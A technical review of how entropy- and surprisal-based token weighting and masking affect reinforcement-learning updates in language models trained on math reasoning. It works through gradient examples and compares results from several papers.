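In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the uncertain words differ between correct and incorrect responses. In each of 2,376 responses by Qwen3-4B-Base to math problems, they compared the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy to the 10% with the lowest. In correct responses, expressions such as "let's" and "consider" were relatively more common among the high-entropy tokens. In incorrect responses, the high-entropy tokens included words such as "try" and "instead", while "finally" and "confirm" were more common among the low-entropy tokens.

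Yeo and colleagues see these last words as signs that a model is confidently committing to a wrong conclusion. Where the words appear may explain some of this confidence. "Finally" tends to come late in a solution, when the model has already written most of what determines the ending, so the next words are easy to predict whether or not they are right.

"Confirm" also fits poorly with the idea that checking goes with uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues found higher entropy in sentences about verifying, but they averaged over every token in each sentence. The model can be nearly certain of the word that introduces a check even if it is less certain of the tokens in the check itself.

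Exploratory words appear at uncertain positions in both successes and failures, so their presence doesn't show that a trace is going well. Hwang and colleagues even report a higher probability for "Wait" in wrong traces. The model may use the word to revise a mistaken line of reasoning. If so, "Wait" would be more common in failed traces because they contain more mistakes to revise, and the correlation can't show whether the word helps or harms.

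### Uncertain words with a settled meaning

*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example of uncertainty that is only about wording, in which the model is uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's".

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) uses a constructed example to distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about content. At a boundary between two thoughts, the connective is highly uncertain, but the content that follows has an entropy of only 0.08. In the middle of a calculation, the connective is nearly certain, but the content has an entropy of 1.34. A list of uncertain connectives would therefore include the boundary and miss the calculation, where the content is more uncertain. The example proves only that this can happen, not that it is common. The same paper cites a 2026 experiment by Candussio and colleagues in which pruning traces by entropy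 no longer beat random pruning once they had removed the effects of formatting and numbers.

### Most of the pattern comes from the base model

The positions at which a model is uncertain change little during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model for 1,360 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets a token's probability rise further before clipping stops the update. They then had the trained model write 16 responses to each question in six sets of math problems, and computed the entropies of the base model and several intermediate versions on the same text. The positions at which the trained model and the base model were uncertain overlapped by 86.67%.

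In a 10,000-token trace, about 1,730 of the final model's 2,000 most uncertain positions would also be among the base model's 2,000 most uncertain. Two random selections of 2,000 positions would share only about 400, or 20%.

Most of the change happened in two short periods. The overlap with the base model was still 98.70% after 112 steps and fell to 93.04% by step 160. It then stayed almost constant until step 800, and by step 864 it was down to 87.45%.

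"Inherited" may be slightly too strong a word for this agreement, because both models are given identical text and any competent model would be nearly certain about the second half of a long word. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison between the trained model and an unrelated one, which would show how much of the overlap is specific to its base model.

For a method that trains only on the top fifth of tokens by entropy, ranking them by the current policy's entropy selects nearly the same positions as ranking them by the base model's. The two measures match less closely if the method instead weights tokens in proportion to their entropy. Wang and colleagues found that positions with high entropy in the base model tended to gain the most entropy during training, while low-entropy positions hardly changed. The ranking can therefore stay much the same while the most uncertain tokens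 receive a growing share of the credit.

The model's uncertainty about particular words can also change much more than the overall pattern. After Huang and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter base model with ordinary GRPO for 256 steps, "wait", "but", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "however" occurred mainly where entropy was low and the model gave them high probability. This is consistent with the 86.67%, since the training methods differed and these words make up only a small part of a trace. For these words, though, weights based on the current policy's surprisal could differ greatly from weights based on the base model's.

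## What does weighting credit by uncertainty do to the update?

Connectives and revision markers often appear at uncertain positions or have low probability, so many uncertainty-based rules give their credit more weight. This doesn't necessarily make the model use them more, because a larger weight increases the updates from failures as well as successes. A word also loses probability whenever the model samples an alternative and training reinforces it. The net effect depends mainly on whether the weight varies with the sampled token.

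### The gradient for one token

At each position the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token on its list. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

πᵥ = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

If the model draws token a, the logarithm of its probability is zₐ − log Σᵤ exp(zᵤ). Raising zₐ raises the first term at a rate of 1. Raising any logit zᵥ also raises the second term, at a rate of πᵥ. The gradient is therefore

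∂ log πₐ / ∂zᵥ = 1 − πₐ if v is the drawn token, and −πᵥ for every other token

The update multiplies these numbers by the advantage, the credit weight and a small step size. Suppose the only possible tokens are "So", with probability 0.9, and "Wait", with probability 0.1, and the advantage is +1. If we ignore the credit weight and step size, drawing "Wait" raises its logit by 0.9 and lowers the logit of "So" by the same amount. Drawing "So" raises its logit by only 0.1 and lowers the logit of "Wait" by the same amount.

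Uniform credit already moves the logits nine times as far when the model samples "Wait" as when it samples "So". But the model samples "Wait" only a ninth as often, so the average change to the "Wait" logit is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

### Methods that damp improbable tokens

Some researchers consider the large updates from improbable tokens a problem. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove that the size of a token's gradient at the logits is between about 1 and 1.41 times (1 − π), multiplied by the token's share of the credit. Deeper in the network, the bounds have different constants but are still proportional to 1 − π.

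They also measured the effect while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Updating only tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating those likely tokens directly. After a normal update, slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens with a positive advantage had become more probable, although the update should have raised them all. The likely tokens' own gradients are so small that changes made for other tokens can easily outweigh them.

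Yang and colleagues' simplest remedy multiplies each token's advantage by απ + (1 − α), where π is the token's probability. With α = 0.3, "Wait" gets a weight of 0.73 and "So" gets 0.97. A second method, Lopti, updates the improbable tokens first and the probable ones second, so that the second update can correct damage from the first. Training in the reverse order did worse than ordinary GRPO and eventually collapsed. On the puzzles, the two methods improved a 3-billion-parameter model's results over GRPO by 35.9% and 38.5% in relative terms. On mathematics, the gains were only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

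Le, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping*, use a different weight that also rises with the token's probability. Their method, TR-GRPO, raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same kind of puzzle from 39% to 63%. They also tried replacing each weight w with 2 − w, which favours improbable tokens. This variant did about as well as plain GRPO.

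Le and colleagues justify the damping by the kinds of tokens involved. Operators, brackets and variable names had the highest average probabilities, and a mistake in one can ruin a solution. Words such as "output", "particular" and "location" had the lowest, and a synonym could often replace them. But if the choice of such a word doesn't affect the reward, its updates already average out to zero under uniform credit. Damping then reduces the random variation around zero, which may be why it helps.

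Damping seems to change a model's wording too. Yang and colleagues counted six groups of words in 4,000 answers from a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Answers with more words such as "since", "because" and "consider" tended to get higher rewards, while those with more words such as "so", "therefore" and "assume" tended to get lower ones. Models trained with damping used more of the first kind and fewer of the second. Yang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of better reasoning. The shift could partly be stylistic, since "B lied, so A is a knight" and "A is a knight because B lied" express the same inference.

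In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce a newer method that reduces a token's credit when its surprisal exceeds the entropy at that position (the expected surprisal) by more than a threshold. They apply it only to traces with a positive advantage, to avoid reinforcing mistakes in traces that reach the right answer. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to mark local errors in such traces and found between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens inside errors at each checkpoint they analysed during the first 50 updates.

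TACO raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight benchmarks from 40.55% with GRPO to 43.79%, while Yang and colleagues' weights reached 41.65%. But a rare token is not always an error. A "Wait" that interrupts a confident but mistaken calculation is far more surprising than one would expect at its position, so TACO would reduce its credit too.

### A token that makes no difference

The effect of a weight is easiest to see with a neutral token, meaning one whose choice doesn't change the chance of success. Every token the model might draw at that position then has the same average advantage, A. Averaging the gradient over the possible draws gives the expected push on the logit of token v:

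A · πᵥ · (wᵥ − w̄)

Here wᵥ is the weight that token v gets when the model draws it, and w̄ is the average weight at the position, Σₐ πₐwₐ. A neutral token gains if its weight is above this average and the advantage is positive.

Under uniform credit every weight is 1, so the expected push is zero. Weighting by entropy also gives zero, because the entropy is the same for every token at the position. It can make the updates at a position larger or smaller, but it doesn't favour any of the tokens there. Lafuente-Mercado likewise requires that a baseline subtracted from the reward not depend on the drawn token. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* similarly calls entropy "unsigned", because it shows where a change is possible but not in which direction.

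A surprisal weight does depend on the drawn token. Its average at a position is the entropy H, so the expected push becomes

A · πᵥ · (sᵥ − H)

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *STARE* that the gradient of entropy H with respect to the logit of token v is πᵥ(sᵥ − H), where πᵥ is the token's probability and sᵥ is its surprisal. Similarly, the gradient of entropy with respect to the model's parameters, ∇H, equals the average of surprisal times ∇ log π. At a neutral position, weighting by surprisal therefore has the same expected effect as adding an entropy term to the objective with the average advantage, A, as its coefficient. The weighting favours rare tokens when A is positive and common ones when A is negative.

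The table applies this to two tokens, "So" with probability 0.9 and "Wait" with probability 0.1, with an advantage of +1 whichever token the model samples. The numbers here and in the next two tables are worked examples, not experimental results.

| Credit weight | Push on "Wait" when drawn | Push on "Wait" when the model draws "So" | Expected push on "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +0.900 | −0.100 | 0 |
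| Entropy | +0.293 | −0.033 | 0 |
| Surprisal | +2.072 | −0.011 | +0.198 |
| Damped, 0.3π + 0.7 | +0.657 | −0.097 | −0.022 |

With an advantage of −1, every sign reverses, so surprisal weights push "Wait" down by 0.198. Damping has the opposite bias, but a much smaller one here. It favours "So" at an advantage of +1 and "Wait" at −1.

### How the sign depends on the text so far

The average advantage at a position is positive if the text so far makes success more likely than usual for the problem, and negative if it makes success less likely.

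Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, so correct traces get an advantage of +1 and incorrect ones −1. After a good start that leads to success 80% of the time, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and surprisal weighting pushes a neutral "Wait" up by 0.6 × 0.198 = 0.119. After a bad start that leads to success 20% of the time, it pushes "Wait" down by the same amount.

This bias can outweigh real evidence about a token. In the next table, the choice between "So" and "Wait" sometimes affects the chance of success:

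| Success after "So" | Success after "Wait" | Expected push on "Wait", uniform credit | Expected push on "Wait", surprisal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | +0.119 |
| 80% | 55% | −0.045 | +0.015 |
| 20% | 45% | +0.045 | −0.015 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | −0.119 |

In the second row, "Wait" is harmful, but surprisal weights still reinforce it because the model succeeds slightly more often after "Wait" than its usual 50%. In the third row, "Wait" more than doubles the chance of success, but surprisal weights discourage it because that chance is still below 50%. Uniform credit changes the probability of "Wait" in the right direction in both cases.

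The third row is more worrying for revision markers, because a second look is most useful when a solution has gone wrong. It also shows that surprisal weighting doesn't always make revision markers more common. If a model mostly writes "wait" in solutions that are already likely to fail, the weighting biases the update against that word.

### Current surprisal and base surprisal

Weights based on current surprisal and on base surprisal have the same effect until training changes the probabilities. With base surprisal, the expected push on a neutral token is

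A · πᵥ · (s⁰ᵥ − s̄⁰)

where s⁰ᵥ is the token's base surprisal and s̄⁰ is its average over the current policy's draws. With a positive advantage, the push favours tokens that the base model finds unlikely, whatever the current policy thinks of them. In the example, the base model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.1 throughout, and the advantage stays at +1:

| Current probability of "Wait" | Expected push, current surprisal | Expected push, base surprisal |
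|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.198 | +0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.549 |
| 0.9 | −0.198 | +0.198 |

Weights based on current surprisal stop favouring "Wait" once it is as common as "So", and favour "So" if "Wait" becomes more common. Weights based on base surprisal keep favouring "Wait", and this effect fades only as the probability of "Wait" approaches 1. An unusual phrasing could therefore almost replace the ordinary one, provided that the advantage stayed positive on average.

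### What the calculation leaves out

These results hold for one small step on text sampled from the current policy, and they treat each position's logits as separate. In a real model, all positions share the same parameters, so reinforcing "Wait" in one context changes its probability in others, and the updates from good and bad starts can partly cancel. Yang and colleagues' measurements show how strong this interference can be.

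Clipping can also create an expected gradient where the calculation gives none. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses training with rewards that are randomly wrong half the time, which makes every token neutral. The expected gradient is zero while a token's probability stays within the clipping limits. Outside them, the gradient can be nonzero, in which case it moves the probability back towards the limits.

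The limits also let the probability of a likely token rise by more than that of an unlikely one. If clipping stops an update once a probability has risen by 20%, a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one at 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses this difference as a possible reason why some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, but describes the evidence as conflicting.

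Finally, many methods divide each token's weight by a total for the whole trace, and that total depends on what the model writes later. Suppose "Wait" leads to a trace of 2,000 tokens and "So" to one of 1,000, and both succeed equally often. If the algorithm divides each trace's credit by its length, as standard GRPO does, "Wait" gets half the weight of "So". The pushes on the two tokens then no longer cancel, and even uniform credit favours the shorter continuation when the advantage is positive.

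### How each draw changes the entropy

Luo and colleagues studied surprisal because they wanted to prevent entropy collapse, in which a model becomes nearly certain of every token during training and its solutions to a problem become almost identical. They calculate how reinforcing a drawn token with probability p changes the entropy at its position. The rate of change is −A · Φ(p), with

Φ(p) = p(log p + H) − Σᵥ πᵥ²(log πᵥ + H)

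They call Φ the entropy sensitivity function. It is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones, and the dividing line is at a surprisal somewhat below the position's entropy. This gives four cases:

| | The model draws a common token | The model draws a rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

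In the two-token example, Φ is 0.040 for "So" and −0.356 for "Wait". Reinforcing "Wait" once raises entropy about nine times as much as reinforcing "So" once lowers it. Since the model draws "So" nine times as often, the effects cancel. Luo and colleagues prove that Φ always averages to zero over the tokens the model draws.

Luo and colleagues attribute entropy collapse to common tokens making up most of each successful trace. But they also prove that frequency alone can't cause it, because each rare token has a larger effect, which makes up for its rarity. Entropy falls only if advantage and probability are related, for instance because the tokens the model already prefers lead to right answers more often. This relationship is the term left over in their formula for the whole batch. They argue that the term is small in long traces, so a slight change of weights should be enough to reverse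 the trend.

In traces with a positive advantage, STARE multiplies the credit of the 10% of tokens with the highest surprisal by 1.1, but only while the average entropy is below 0.3. In tests without this condition, a multiplier of 1.01 already slowed the collapse in entropy, 1.05 made entropy rise steadily, and 2 made it grow out of control.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, STARE scored 44.2% on the 2024 AIME problems and 23.8% on the 2025 problems, while a strengthened version of GRPO scored 37.1% and 17.7%. These gains don't show that the extra credit went to good decisions. Luo and colleagues also tested one intervention for each of the four cases in the table, either strengthening the updates that raise entropy or weakening those that lower it. All four beat the baseline, scoring between 39.6% and 44.2% on the 2024 problems. Two of them don't change the credit of rare tokens, so at least part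 of the benefit probably comes from keeping the model's output varied.

STARE also made a 32-billion-parameter model use more words of contrast, hesitation and correction. The tokens it selected for extra credit often included "but", "instead" and "verification". Luo and colleagues see this as a sign of deeper exploration, but call their word count a rough diagnostic.

The neutral-token calculation suggests a simpler possibility, that STARE's weighting favors "Wait" even if the word makes no difference. STARE raises the weight of rare tokens only when the advantage is positive, so failures don't reverse the bias. If "Wait" has a weight of 1.1 in successes, its expected push there is 0.1 × (1.1 − 1.01) = +0.009. In failures its weight is 1, and the push is zero. The effect is small, but training repeats it over thousands of steps. Luo and colleagues also counted words per thousand answers,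 and STARE's answers grew longer during training, which would raise the count of almost any word.

TACO has the opposite bias. It reduces the credit of rare tokens only in successes, so it tends to make rare neutral tokens less common. *Delightful Policy Gradient* gives rare actions more weight in successes and less in failures, which favours rare neutral tokens in both.

### What happens to the tokens the model didn't draw

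An update also changes the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't draw. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, show that the probability of an undrawn token i changes in proportion to

A · pᵢ · (C − pₛ − pᵢ)

where pₛ is the probability of the drawn token and C is the sum of all the squared probabilities at the position. They call a drawn token a peak if its probability is at least C, and a valley if it is lower.

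Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 for "So" and 0.1 each for "Wait" and "Hmm", which makes C = 0.66. If the model draws "Wait" and the advantage is +1, then per unit of step size the probability of "Wait" rises by 0.146, that of "So" falls by 0.192, and that of "Hmm" rises by 0.046, even though the model didn't draw "Hmm". The logit of "Hmm" falls slightly, but the logit of "So" falls much further, so "Hmm" picks up some of the probability that "So" loses. Reinforcing one rare word can therefore make other words more likely at the same position, whether or not they mean the same thing.

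YSS and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3-3B, on mathematics problems using only one type of token at a time:

| Tokens used for training | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks, positive advantage | Fell | Stable, but soon stopped improving |
| Valleys, positive advantage | Rose | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
| Peaks, negative advantage | Rose | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
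| Valleys, negative advantage | Fell | Improved early, then collapsed into confident, repetitive text |

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also finds that entropy rises when training puts more weight on improbable tokens in successes, or on probable tokens in failures.

The second row fits the neutral-token calculation. If training keeps the updates from "Wait" and discards those from "So", the expected push on "Wait" at an advantage of +1 is 0.1 × 0.9 = +0.09, because the updates from "So" no longer offset it. The same happens to every rare token in a successful trace, including stray words that didn't contribute to the success. When YSS and colleagues trained on both peaks and valleys, but only those with a positive advantage, the model did about as well as with DAPO.

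Choosing tokens by their own probability is therefore very different from choosing positions by entropy, even though both give some tokens a weight of 1 and others 0. Choosing a position keeps the updates from all the tokens the model might draw there, so the updates from neutral tokens still cancel.

### Why does an added entropy bonus have any effect?

Cheng and colleagues add a bonus to each token's advantage that grows with the entropy at its position:

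bonus = min(0.4 · Hₜ, |A| / 2)

The factor 0.4 is the paper's setting for GRPO. The paper treats the bonus as a constant when computing the gradient, so unlike an ordinary entropy term, the bonus doesn't directly reward the model for being uncertain.

Without the cap of |A| / 2, the bonus would depend only on the position, so its expected contribution to the update would be zero for every token, including those that affect success. This is consistent with an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Base-7B with and without the cap. Across eight benchmarks, the average score was 52.0 with the cap and 48.5 without it. Plain GRPO's published scores on the same benchmarks average 48.4, so the uncapped bonus made almost no difference overall, although it beat GRPO on five of the eight.

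The cap changes this because it depends on the advantage, and so on whether the trace succeeded. It applied to 84% of the bonuses at the start of training and 38% at the end. Where it applies, a positive advantage grows by half and a negative one shrinks by half. What this does depends on how many traces in the group are right:

| Right traces in a group of four | Normal advantages, right and wrong | With the capped bonus | Gap between right and wrong |
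|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 and −0.58 | +2.60 and −0.29 | 25% larger |
| 2 | +1.00 and −1.00 | +1.50 and −0.50 | Unchanged |
| 3 | +0.58 and −1.73 | +0.87 and −0.87 | 25% smaller |

The expected push on a token depends on the gap between the advantages for right and wrong traces, because a constant added to both averages out. At uncertain positions, the capped bonus therefore makes the model learn more from problems it usually fails and less from those it usually solves. This may explain part of the improvement even if uncertain tokens aren't especially valuable. A neutral token still gets no expected push, because the size of the advantage doesn't depend on which token the model draws.

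A bonus can also have effects that don't show up in the average. It strengthens whichever token the model happens to draw, and with only a few traces per problem, these changes don't cancel exactly. Suppose two tokens each start at 50%, and chance moves one to 60% and the other to 40%, with each equally likely to gain. The average probabilities stay the same, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 whichever token gains. Over many steps, such random changes can make a model settle on one of two equally good phrasings.

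*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out that adding a bonus also changes the total advantage in a trace, so a trace with many uncertain positions gets a different overall update from one with few. An entropy bonus can therefore change how much the model learns from a whole solution, even if the uncertainty is only about wording.

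## What happens when only the most uncertain tokens are trained?

A direct way to test whether uncertain tokens matter is to train only on them. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as training on all tokens for a small model, and clearly better for larger ones. In later experiments, leaving out most tokens also did little harm, but it often did not improve results.

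### The top-20% experiment

Wang and colleagues built on DAPO. Besides its higher clipping limit, DAPO has no KL penalty, discards groups in which all traces are right or all are wrong, and averages over all the tokens in a group instead of averaging each trace separately. They added a mask m to its objective:

J = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ · Lᵢₜ

Here L is the usual clipped term, including the advantage, for token t of trace i, and N is the number of tokens in the group. Each batch has its own entropy threshold, which a fifth of its tokens reach. The mask is 1 for those tokens and 0 for the others. The threshold applies to the whole batch, so a trace with many uncertain positions keeps more than a fifth of its tokens, and a confident trace keeps fewer.

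They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with and without the mask. All other settings were the same, including a maximum answer length of 20,480 tokens. They then tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, two of them from AIME, with 16 answers per question. The table gives averages over the six:

| Model size | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Answer length, all tokens | Answer length, top 20% |
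|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 66.59% | 70.69% | 5,849 | 7,227 |
| 14 billion | 61.40% | 64.39% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| 8 billion | 53.71% | 54.23% | 4,022 | 5,508 |

The gains were 4.10, 2.99 and 0.53 points. They came mostly from AIME, where the largest model improved by 7.71 points on the 2024 problems and 11.04 on the 2025 problems. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 11 points is about three more problems solved on average. On MATH500 and Minerva, two of the other benchmarks, the same model gained 0.52 and 0.12 points. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

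The 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well when trained on the 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens with the highest entropy. The two larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy greatly reduced its accuracy.

The advantage carried over to programming problems, although the 32-billion-parameter model had trained almost entirely on mathematics. Wang and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B, which at first solved only about 1% of the training problems. They trained it on 10,000 correct solutions from a Qwen model before starting reinforcement learning. The mask helped here too, but the scores were so low that the researchers consider this result less convincing.

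They attribute the result to exploration. Until performance began to level off, average entropy stayed higher when training on the top 20% of tokens than on the top 10%, the top 50% or all of them. They suggest that the smallest model lacks the capacity to benefit from the extra exploration that helps the larger ones.

### What the mask removes

Discarding 80% of the tokens removes much less than 80% of the gradient, because likely tokens have small gradients. When two tokens have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the gradient is on average about 250 times smaller than when both have a probability of 0.5. About half the positions in Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B traces were at least as certain as the 0.999 case.

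In *GMTS*, Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026) prove a more general link between entropy and gradient size. As the probability of the chosen token approaches 1, the ratio of its log gradient size to the log entropy also approaches 1. Ranking tokens by entropy within a single trace is therefore close to ranking them by gradient size.

This makes it hard to tell why training on the other 80% of tokens failed. That run left out most of the gradient as well as the forking tokens, so the model may have had little to learn from.

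Training on only the low-entropy tokens doesn't always do so badly. In *GMTS*, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which initially averaged 13.03% on five benchmarks. Training on all tokens raised the average to 41.06%, and training on the top 20% by entropy raised it to 40.01%. Training on the bottom 80% raised it to 35.81%, a gain 81% as large as that from all tokens. The model could evidently learn much of what it learned from either set. Some of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format, since the starting score was so low. The learning rate was also 30 times as high as Wang and colleagues', which could have helped small gradients have an effect.

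Masking the other tokens may also make the selected tokens move the parameters further than they would in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues still divided the sum by N, the number of all tokens, so each selected token kept its ordinary weight. But Adam-type optimisers, the usual choice for language models, divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, which partly compensates for the gradient the mask removes. Dividing by the number of selected tokens instead would make the gradient five times as large, but the optimiser would mostly cancel that factor out.

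One would need to train on a random 20% of tokens to separate the effect of choosing uncertain tokens from these other effects. Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper doesn't include such a run.

### A random fifth of the tokens

In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO on either all tokens or a random subset, in which each token had a 20% chance of counting towards the loss. Their first setup used 40% of the training data and a sample of the benchmark questions. The model scored 42.60% after training on the random subset and 43.55% after training on all tokens, so the random subset gave 97.8% of the full score. Averaged over the last five checkpoints, it gave 96.4%.

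The reason is statistical. A random subset gives the same gradient as the full set on average, plus some noise. Li and colleagues estimate the expected squared error as

(1 − p) / (p · T) · V

where p is the share of tokens kept, T is the number of tokens and V is the average squared size of one token's gradient. With p = 0.2 this is 4V/T, so the noise shrinks as the number of tokens grows. In a batch of 256 traces with 1,000 tokens each, a random fifth still leaves about 51,000 tokens.

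For a second setup, Li and colleagues used all the training data, repeated the runs and added the top 20% by next-token entropy, the measure that Wang and colleagues used:

| Tokens trained | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.24 | 25.69 | 71.80 | 34.39 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 32.83 | 22.94 | 70.91 | 33.70 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 1.84 | 33.67 | 27.47 | 74.41 | 34.35 |

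On average, training on the most uncertain tokens gave a score 0.65 points higher than training on randomly chosen ones. The average for the uncertain tokens varied by 1.14 points between runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance. On AIME, where Wang and colleagues had found their largest gains, the score fell by about two thirds with the most uncertain tokens, while a random fifth of tokens did better than full training.

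Training on a fifth of the tokens works only for some choices of tokens. When Li and colleagues trained on the 20% with the lowest entropy, accuracy stayed close to zero on most benchmarks and the answers shrank to almost nothing. The model improved steadily when trained on the 20% that contributed most to the loss, but learned hardly anything from the 20% that contributed least. Training on the first fifth of each answer failed almost completely, and training on the last fifth did better but remained well below full training. A random sample avoids these problems because it includes tokens of every kind from every part of the answer.

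In any batch, the random sample keeps about a fifth of the forking tokens, or 4% of all tokens. These supply much of its gradient, so its success doesn't show that uncertain positions are unimportant. A model can learn nearly as much from a small sample of them, even when they are mixed with many tokens that contribute very little.

### The same mask in other experiments

Huang and colleagues compared the top-20% mask with ordinary GRPO at two model sizes. In their off-policy runs, each batch of traces served for eight updates, so the policy had already changed by the time of the later ones. In the on-policy runs, each batch served for only one. They also tested Clip-Higher, the part of DAPO that raises the upper clipping limit, without any mask. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

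| Model | Training | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Off-policy | 51.13 | 56.16 | 55.88 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | On-policy | 57.43 | – | 57.51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | Off-policy | 47.29 | 51.48 | 51.49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | On-policy | 48.56 | – | 50.73 |

For the 14-billion-parameter model, the mask's advantage over GRPO was 4.75 points off-policy and 0.08 on-policy. Clipping probably explains most of the difference between these two results. Huang and colleagues ran each method with the settings from its public code, and Wang and colleagues' settings include the higher clipping limit. If the masked run used that limit too, it differed from GRPO in both the mask and the limit, and the limit alone was enough to produce the whole gain. The limit has no effect in on-policy training because the policy hasn't changed since it generated the traces.

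This explanation can't account for Wang and colleagues' own result, because both of their runs used the higher limit. The nearest equivalent here is the comparison with Clip-Higher, where the mask changed the score by −0.28 points at 14 billion parameters and +0.01 at 32 billion.

The results may disagree partly because Huang and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens during training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model trained with the mask wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem. If the mask helps by making longer solutions possible, a tight limit would hide the benefit.

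The 32-billion-parameter model's 2.17-point gain in on-policy training is better evidence for the mask, since clipping played no part. But with the mask, the model scored 2.67 points lower on OlympiadBench, and its largest gain was on the small AIME sets. Huang and colleagues also report the best score each method reached during training, which makes small differences less reliable.

Results for smaller models are mixed. Yeo and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. They also tested the two base models on eight kinds of logic and word puzzles that weren't part of the training:

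| Model | Mathematics, GRPO | Mathematics, top 20% | Puzzles, GRPO | Puzzles, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.5 | 24.5 | 29.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 26.8 | 29.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4 | 70.2 | – | – |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | 73.3 | 73.7 | – | – |

The smaller base model gained only on the puzzles and the larger one only on mathematics. Qwen3-8B-Base gained almost 3 points, much more than the 0.53 that Wang and colleagues found for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. But their models scored higher after ordinary training, with 33% on AIME 2024 compared with 15% here. The benefit of the mask therefore seems to depend on the training setup as well as on model size.

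*GMTS* has the widest set of comparisons, covering two model sizes, two training algorithms and three subjects (mathematics, programming and common-sense questions). Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy beat training on all tokens in six of the twelve tests and lost in the other six, scoring 0.3 points lower on average. For the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the top 50% gave the highest score of the fractions Lv and colleagues tried, with both algorithms.

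### Filters that use more than entropy

The method that Lv, Zhang and Zhang propose, also called GMTS, is to rank tokens by an estimate of their actual gradient:

score = | entropy × ratio × advantage |

The ratio compares the token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the trace, and it starts at 1. The score drops to zero if clipping has cancelled the token's update, so the method doesn't waste its selection on tokens that can't affect the model. (A further term applies when the algorithm has a KL penalty.)

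Including the advantage in the score changes which traces the selected tokens come from. In the earlier group, where one trace out of four is right, the advantage is +1.73 for the right trace and −0.58 for each wrong one. A token with an entropy of 0.4 in the right trace scores 0.69, while a token with an entropy of 1.0 in a wrong trace scores 0.58. GMTS therefore ranks the token from the right trace higher, whereas ranking by entropy alone would reverse the order.

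GMTS trained on the top 20% of tokens by this score and beat full training in all twelve tests, by 0.3 to 2.1 points (1.1 on average). Each test used only one random seed, but such consistent gains are unlikely to be luck. Entropy alone did not show this pattern, so the benefit seems to come from the other parts of the score. GMTS may help mainly by focusing on surprising outcomes and skipping clipped tokens.

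*GMTS* also reports a gain of 2.4 points over full training for an 8-billion-parameter model. This evidence is weaker because the paper takes the other methods' scores from Wang and colleagues, who allowed answers five times as long during training.

RSI-S, from *Which Tokens Matter?*, chooses tokens by the Relative Surprisal Index, which compares a token's surprisal with the entropy at its position. Lv and colleagues keep a token only if its index is between −6 and an upper bound, which they set to 0.95, 0.9 or 0.8 depending on the model. The upper bound removes very predictable tokens, and the lower one removes tokens that are far more surprising than the position would suggest. The two-token examples show how this differs from an entropy threshold of 0.672:

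| Probabilities of the two tokens | Entropy threshold | RSI-S with bounds −6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Keeps both | Keeps both |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Drops both | Keeps the likelier token only |
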